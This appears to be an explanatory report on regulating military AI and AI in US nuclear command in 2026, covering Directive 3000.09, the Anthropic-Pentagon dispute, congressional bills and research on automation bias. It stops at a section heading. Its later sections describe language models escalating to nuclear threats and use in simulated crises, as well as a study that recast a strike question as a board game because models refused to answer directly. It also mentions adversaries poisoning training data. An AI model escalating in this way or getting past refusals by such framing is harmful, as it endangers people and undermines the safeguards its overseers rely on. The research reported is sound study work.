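# Arms control perspectives on regulating autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command and control

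## Military AI, the Pentagon's current rules and the bills of 2026

Arms control limits, by agreement or by law, how many weapons a state may hold, of what kinds, and how it may test, deploy or use them. The best-known examples are treaties between rival powers, such as New START, which capped US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals until it expired early in 2026. A state can also restrict its own forces by domestic law. In 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills to limit the military's use of artificial intelligence in weapons, target selection and the command of nuclear forces.

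Much of the expert commentary on those bills comes from the Arms Control Association (ACA), a private US membership organisation that advocates arms control and publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*. Daryl Kimball is its executive director. Xiaodon Liang, a senior policy analyst, coordinates its work on nuclear "firebreaks", barriers that stop an AI system's output from leading to nuclear use without human approval. Michael Klare, a senior fellow, writes on military technology. The ACA's staff want binding limits and judge a bill largely by how close it comes to imposing them.

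### Weapons, software and nuclear command

People use "autonomous weapon" for everything from a homing missile to a chatbot that suggests targets. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into weapons. The Pentagon does have its own definitions, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), an internal policy better known as Directive 3000.09.

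The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The US Navy's Phalanx gun is an old example. When its crew has switched it to automatic, it finds incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without anyone picking the individual targets. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" because the crew can override it, but still counts it as autonomous.

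A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A pilot who chooses an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is using one. The weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The key legal phrase is "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A munition sent against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same munition is autonomous if it is sent to search a valley for any tank of that model. Because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, an inspector could not always tell the two apart by looking at the hardware.

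A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets, plans or options, which a human then accepts or rejects; it does not fire weapons itself. The largest known example comes from the 2026 US war on Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* described AI-powered targeting tools that helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, reportedly played a part in those attacks, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Critics doubt how meaningful human approval is at that pace, though staff may have spent longer on each target, since many work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the list beforehand. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an essay for the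 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls the "decision support" label dangerously misleading because an officer who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them.

Directive 3000.09 barely covers this kind of software, which influences what people decide to shoot at but is not built into a weapon. The directive exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that only proposes targets is hard to call a weapon. It does require tests of any AI built into a weapon, so NOTUS overstated the gap when it reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it.

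Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack, inform the president and carry out a nuclear order. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, command posts, and the links to missile crews, bombers and submarines. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs NC3 and commands the nuclear forces, told a House committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission and help it interpret vast data streams. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy, cites that testimony. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not cover decision-support tools inside NC3, because they do not launch anything.

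### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive's central rule is that developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and several of the 2026 bills copy the phrase unchanged. It also sets more concrete requirements. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and tries to defeat it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.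 A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or return to the operator for further input.

The directive does not ban any weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the policy did not require a "human in the loop" either and did not contain the phrase. The phrase is also absent from the 2023 text. Yet in June 2026 a defense official, citing the directive, told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". This cannot be true of every shot, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its targets without an operator taking part at that moment. People are involved earlier, when they design the weapon, set its limits and decide to turn it on.

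For autonomous weapons, the directive adds a senior review at two stages. The first is before formal development, roughly when a programme moves from maturing a technology to engineering a product. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior US military officer) must all approve. They verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

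The second gate comes before fielding, when troops get the weapon for operational use. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials now look for results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Training must be available to the operators, the full legal review must be complete, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. If the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or target set later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon goes back through both gates.

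Many weapons never reach the first gate. The directive excuses these from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, so long as they fire at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same condition;
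- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming.

The Phalanx gun, in its usual role, fits the second of these. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. The outlet suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or the programmes that did had received waivers. In the first case the review would have been idle for seven years, and in the second officials would have bypassed it, so Congress could learn little from either about how well it works.

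The safety standard that the reviewers apply also leaves room for judgement. The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary expressly excludes the lowest possible risk as the standard, since a weapon could achieve that only by never firing. This is reasonable for a military, but it lets the department that wants the weapon decide how much risk is acceptable.

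### A rule the executive can rewrite

Officials and critics agreed that the 2023 revision changed little. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision set up a working group to support the senior reviewers and clarified which weapons need review. The Arms Control Association found the new version "remarkably similar" to the old one and noted that it still did not explain the key phrase about human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) was harsher, arguing that the directive eases the way for continued development and purchase of autonomous weapons, provided that the Pentagon follows existing law and its own procedures, and that the revision wasted a chance to clear up the 2012 version's ambiguities.

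The Pentagon also has limited capacity to carry out its own policy. Before approving a weapon that uses AI, senior reviewers must check it against the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for putting its ethical principles into practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete as of April, so part of what reviewers check weapons against is unfinished. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and the council meant to coordinate the work had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken up the staff's time (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

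A deputy secretary of defense signed the directive, and another can replace it without a vote in Congress. This mattered little for a decade because administrations of both parties left the policy mostly unchanged, but it began to matter in 2026.

### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models by the military. AI companies commonly forbid certain uses of their products, but under this policy the military would no longer accept conditions stricter than the law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

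Anthropic refused the Pentagon's proposed contract changes, which would have removed the company's safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The refusal was narrower than some accounts suggest, since Claude's reported part in the Iran strikes shows that Anthropic's terms allowed a good deal of military work, including targeting support. Directive 3000.09 neither defines nor uses the term "fully autonomous", so the two sides were arguing over a boundary that is not in the Pentagon's own policy.

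The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It cut Anthropic off from contracts and designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. It also ordered Claude removed from all military systems, according to Getto. Responsible Statecraft reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX meanwhile accepted the Pentagon's terms, allowing it to use their technology on classified networks for all lawful purposes.

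The government had made two designations under two different laws, and Anthropic's court challenges to them have so far had opposite results. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the military may let a machine choose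 targets.

### The memorandum of 5 June

President Donald Trump extended the policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and its general aim is faster adoption of AI. Three of its provisions concern limits on military use of AI.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews of the directive after that. It told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system US forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directed agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

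The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads the last of these as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little looser. It refers to a company's capability to block or alter a system, and a written condition in a contract is not obviously such a capability. But after the treatment of Anthropic, a vendor's lawyers would be unwise to rely on that distinction.

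Trump's memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the new document's assurances about constitutional rights and privacy as lip service. A closing clause, standard in such orders, states that the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so nobody can use the memorandum as grounds to sue an agency that ignores those assurances.

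The deadline for the new directive drew practical objections. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets. Gallego (2026) also warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict US bases or overflight, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first published the letter's contents. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June but had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. The September deadline passed, and by early December there was no public report of a revised directive.

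The Pentagon meanwhile pressed ahead with its plans for autonomous forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer for the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the memo told staff to confer with lawmakers by the end of December about the powers it would need. It added that if legislation is not forthcoming, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

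### Why the argument moved to Congress

When a vendor can impose conditions, the law, the Pentagon's own policy and the contract all limit what the military does with a model. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy removes the contract as a separate limit. The directive remains, but the executive can change it, and Trump has ordered a change. That leaves the law, meaning the Constitution, the law of war, treaties and statutes. None of the Pentagon's documents cites a statute that forbids a weapon from choosing its own human targets. If Congress enacted one, the prohibition would immediately apply under every "any lawful use" contract, a consequence the phrase's drafters may not have intended, and no company would have to negotiate for it or risk its business to defend it.

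Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) tied a Senate draft, part of the annual defense bill, to the dispute with Anthropic. The draft would bar the use of AI to apply lethal force without human judgment, or to monitor, track or profile people in the United States. These restrictions resemble the two limits that Anthropic had tried to keep by contract.

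In his July speech, Kimball told the assembly, "Changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate." He said the men who run the few powerful AI companies have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on". He called for clear and enforceable prohibitions through new national legislation and international agreements. The events of 2026 are good evidence for both of his concerns. A president ordered the main policy rewritten within 90 days, and when one company held to its limits, its competitors took the work. Getto also concludes that the law should set the bounds, and that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley should set them alone.

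The Pentagon replies that a vendor should not set military policy. Soldiers and officials answer to an elected president through what the White House memorandum calls an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", while a software company answers to its owners. A defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with its operator and the operator's superiors, not "within the software itself". The Pentagon's argument has force, because a firm that could switch off a model during an operation, or decide which wars deserved its help, would hold a power over national defence that voters never gave it.

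But the reply is aimed at companies, and it does little to answer Kimball, who does not want companies in charge either. The memorandum appeals to the democratic process, which includes Congress, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. If we accept the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic, it is a reason for legislators to write the limits themselves.

A better objection to legislation is that it goes out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be out of date six months later, and that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to battle. A directive is easier to amend than a statute, which is an advantage when the technology changes this fast, but is also why Kimball distrusts it. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told the same outlet that he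 was not very worried about the coming rewrite because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about the use of force. Such a statute could set the principle and leave the testing manuals to the Pentagon.

### The bills

The proposals overlap a good deal. Democrats, who are in the minority in the Senate, wrote most of them. The sponsors differ mainly over how much the Pentagon may do with permission and who gives that permission. Liang and Responsible Statecraft describe most of the proposals.

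Sponsors try to attach such bills to the annual defense authorization act, which sets US defense policy, because Congress treats it as a bill that must pass. A stand-alone bill can expire in committee, but a provision in the authorization act goes to the president along with measures that few members are willing to vote down.

| Date | Sponsors | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sen. Ed Markey and Rep. Ted Lieu, with Reps. Don Beyer and Ken Buck | Forbids the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch; had sponsors from both parties |
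| 17 March 2026 | Sen. Elissa Slotkin (S. 4113, the AI Guardrails Act) | Bars autonomous killing without "appropriate" human judgment, AI nuclear launch and domestic spying without a legal basis; the defense secretary may waive the limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances |
| 2 June 2026 | Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act) | Requires senior approval and notice to Congress for "high-consequence" uses of AI, and a vote of both chambers before the Pentagon fields fully autonomous weapons |
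| 8 June 2026 | Sen. Adam Schiff (S. 4697) | Covers autonomous weapons and military AI, with more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the Coons-Reed bill |
| 8 June 2026 | Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Writes the directive's human judgment standard and review process into law and bans AI nuclear launch; the main source of the Senate committee's text |
| Mid-2026 | Sen. Mark Kelly and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam | Covers autonomous weapons and military AI; the Senate committee's text takes in substantial portions of it |
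| 17 July 2026 | Reps. Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | A House proposal on military AI, introduced after both armed services committees had approved their drafts of the authorization act |

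## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war while a human still gives the order

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Arms controllers welcome the promise but think it leaves most of the danger in place. A president can personally give the order because of false information that software helped produce. Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but clearly insufficient.

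Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has made this argument in the most detail. He ran Project Maven, which brought AI into the Pentagon's analysis of drone video, and was later the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. At an ACA event in September, he said that the most consequential risks "may not come from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons" (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He worries more about AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe to be true.

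### Five steps to a nuclear launch

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process involving many connected systems, though people often picture it as a single decision by a head of state. Leaders may have weeks to complete the process, or only minutes if they mean to fire before incoming missiles land. It has roughly five steps.

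| Step | What happens | Where AI may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars watch for launches | Filtering out false missile tracks, spotting faulty sensors |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signals show an attack, and by whom | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture |
| Options | Planners prepare responses for the president | Predicting the effects of strikes, drafting a menu of responses |
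| Order | The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and how | Summaries and forecasts that the president and advisers read |
| Execution | Crews authenticate the order and launch | Protecting networks from intruders; in the extreme case, launching without a crew |

Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered NC3. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Goes to War* that the Pentagon is integrating it into "every aspect" of NC3, as part of a modernisation estimated to cost $154 billion over ten years. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. The head of Strategic Command has since called AI "integral" to the command's mission, but that mission is much wider than NC3. Analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks in 2026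 mentioned some work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity and said the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The public record therefore supports Shanahan's account better than Klare's. It shows AI mostly in the systems around NC3, where it can affect assessments and options even if nobody has decided to give it a nuclear role.

### How each risk works

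AI could leave people less time for judgment. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A president who wants to respond before it lands must wait for officers to detect the launch, assess it and prepare options, then decide early enough for crews to carry out the order. Faster software would give the president more time to decide, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists among AI's stabilising effects. But Kimball expects militaries to use the time saved to operate faster, which would leave people less time to examine both the decisions and the plans behind them. Senior military officials from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China gave a similar warning about warfare in general at a Singapore defence summit, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

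People who lack the time and attention to check a machine's output tend to accept it, a tendency known as **automation bias**. Kimball and Shanahan both expect it to be worst in a crisis. Kimball's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that AI systems are well known for projecting confidence when they are wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of mixed quality.

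Klare expects AI to generate possible US responses to a detected attack, from limited counterstrikes to full retaliation. The software might misjudge what the enemy has done, or offer options so tilted towards escalation that leaders do not look for others. Kimball has the same concern about "adaptive targeting", in which algorithms devise new strike options during a war. Human staff officers also leave options out, but a president can ask them why there is no option to wait. If a model wrote the list, the president may get no useful answer.

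**False confidence from fused data.** Two independent reports of an attack are much stronger evidence than one, but software that merges many sources can make it hard to tell whether reports are independent. Suppose a satellite misreads a flash, a model uses the reading to raise its threat estimate, and an intelligence summary cites the estimate. The president then sees three sources that agree, though all of them rest on the same flash. Shanahan calls such chains cascading effects, and he thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. If an analyst uses a language model for a non-nuclear task, its output could influence a broader assessment and, through it, a nuclear plan.

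**Poisoned data and cyberattack.** An adversary could corrupt a model's training data, break into the networks that feed it, or fake a recording of a political leader. Although few governments would want to provoke a nuclear launch against themselves, a government might well want to blind a rival's warning system or make the rival's officers doubt true reports. The rival could take either as preparation for a first strike.

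If the same network carries orders for conventional and nuclear forces, an attack meant to disrupt a conventional campaign also threatens the nuclear arsenal, and the victim cannot easily tell whether the attacker intended that. Kimball calls this an "entanglement" risk and reports that the Pentagon plans to share networks in this way. He also fears that badly configured software, written mainly for conventional operations, could cause an accidental nuclear launch. Strategic Command sees integration as a benefit. In October 2024 its commander spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

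**Tracking submarines and mobile missiles.** Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide that assurance because they are hard to find. If a rival had a 10% chance of finding and destroying each of a country's four missile submarines at sea, and the chances were independent, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of destroying all four. If AI-assisted tracking raised the chance for each submarine to 80%, the chance of destroying all four would be 41%. The rival might then be tempted to strike first, and the country with the submarines might fire early for fear of losing them. Shanahan considers this an especially destabilising scenario. It could arise even if neither side used AI in its nuclear command, so a ban on AI launching weapons would not prevent it.

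### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite misread sunlight on clouds as five US missiles, as NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* recounts. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer at the console, concluded that the alarm was false. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, according to the Irregular Warfare Center.

The error occurred at the sensing step, and Petrov caught it at assessment. Nobody went on to prepare options, give an order or launch. His superiors might also have caught the mistake, so we can't be sure that he alone prevented a war. He later said he doubted the warning because a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system.

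A modern system might have stopped the alarm earlier. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Other software would look for patterns in the readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Either might have flagged the reflections. A program that also used radar data, which showed no missiles, could have marked the warning as doubtful before Petrov had to decide.

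But a model trained on past launches does badly on conditions missing from its training data, and the system's designers had not prepared for that night's alignment of satellite, sun and cloud. If the model had classed the reflections as missiles, Petrov would have seen an alert with a high confidence score. He did face something close to that, since by his own account the computer rated the alarm's reliability as high. He overrode it partly because he knew the system was immature, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have had less reason to do so.

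Petrov's argument about the five missiles depended on an idea of how a nuclear war would start. Agahi doubts that AI systems have this kind of political and military context. A language model could probably produce Petrov's argument today, because it can learn from many accounts of the incident. It is much harder to know whether the model would find the right argument for an alarm unlike any on record.

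If Petrov had reported an attack, software for preparing response options would have drafted them for a war that was not happening. A Soviet leader who then chose one would still have complied with any rule requiring a human to make the decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a nuclear crisis. The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's move. The action did not have to match the stated intention, and the 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

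In 95% of the games, at least one player crossed the threshold that Payne sets for tactical nuclear use, and 76% reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

One model, GPT-5.2, crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This fits the arms controllers' concern about having less time to decide. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of those scenarios.

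The 95% figure counts every game in which a player took any action above a certain rung, including threats of strategic attack, so some of these games may have involved threats and no detonation. Payne also programmed random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and at least one occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2's already extreme moves to the top of the scale. An average game also contained about 31 choices, and any one of them could put the game over the threshold. If every choice had carried an independent 9% chance of crossing it, about 95% of games would have done so.

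Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested AI models on single choices. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country the model was advising and how some questions were framed, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

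The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never recommended it. These results do not fit Klare's March 2026 statement that all of the leading models had tended towards escalation in war games, including "the precipitous use of nuclear weapons", though it is a fair description of Payne's games.

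If the models advised a president, their inconsistency may matter more than their average aggression. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

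The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the final round of a contest between two invented nations, only one of which had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' account of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The set-up was highly artificial. Launching won the game with no possibility of retaliation, and the researchers presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

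Such abstraction may encourage escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that computer-assisted wargames produce more nuclear use because they hide the ethical and other non-material costs of conflict. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results cannot show whether a model would escalate more or less readily than a general. Their multiple-choice format left out options a human adviser might suggest, such as sending a private signal or asking for more information. The findings apply only to the model versions tested, and the leading US developers have since released newer ones.

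No one in this debate proposes letting a language model decide on a launch, so the effect of its advice on officials matters more. None of these simulations included an official, but they do show that the advice can change with the wording or the deadline, or from one run to the next, which is a good reason not to rely on one answer.

### Automation bias among future officers

Kahn and two colleagues tested how people respond to such advice, and the results were mildly encouraging for the Pentagon. One of the colleagues, Michael Horowitz, oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

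Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

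Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of being misled when the advice was wrong, and the public about 18%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to how often the public did.

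Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. This number is less informative, because the study counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it. The trial counts suggest that many of these people had already answered correctly.

The result counts against the idea that soldiers will simply accept the machine's answer. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they did not test that. Naming aircraft in a survey is also very different from judging a nuclear warning, because a cadet could check the picture again but a president cannot look at the missiles. The participants were students with nothing at stake, and the experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert. Even the cadets' 8% would be a worrying rate for officers who had to judge false nuclear alarms.

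People can also override a computer that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Keeping a human in the process therefore protects against some errors, as when Petrov rightly distrusted his computer, but introduces others.

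### Strategic Command's case for AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) searched recent work and found that most writing from outside the US military takes a negative view of AI in nuclear weapons systems. US Strategic Command sees benefits in it. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He told a Senate panel in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that it would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, testified in March 2026 about AI's place in the command's mission. Correll has also said that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, so the command recognises the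 danger of corrupted data.

A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the United States to recognise an attack in time and respond. A surprise attack would look more attractive to an adversary that believed it could overwhelm American analysts with data, or destroy the command system before they had worked out what was happening. Faster analysis makes such an attack less attractive. This argument is sound for deliberate attacks, but Kimball and Shanahan are mostly worried about mistakes.

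Better warning data could help prevent mistakes. Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. If such tools work, fewer false alarms will reach the people who prepare options.

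Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000 and a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About 1% of alarms are then real. If AI cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000, about 9% are real. Officers then have better grounds for believing each alarm, even though ten out of every eleven are still false. The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how many false alarms there are and how likely leaders are to act on one. In this example, AI lowers that risk unless leaders become at least ten times as likely to act on a false alarm.

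People outside the military don't have the real numbers, and people inside it may not either, because nuclear crises are too rare to provide them. Shanahan writes that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He accepts that AI could improve early warning, treaty verification and warhead safety, but judges that the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. He wants detailed studies of how AI affects nuclear decisions, including through conventional systems, and outright prohibitions where the studies show that the combined effects are too dangerous, but he does not want to halt the military's adoption of AI. At a minimum, he would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

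## Legal bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons

The United States already has one statutory provision on AI and nuclear weapons, a policy statement that Congress passed in 2024. Several of the 2026 bills would add an actual prohibition. All of these texts are meant to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war on its own, but some regulate the decision to launch, some regulate carrying it out, and one also regulates the choice of targets.

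### From a funding ban to a policy statement

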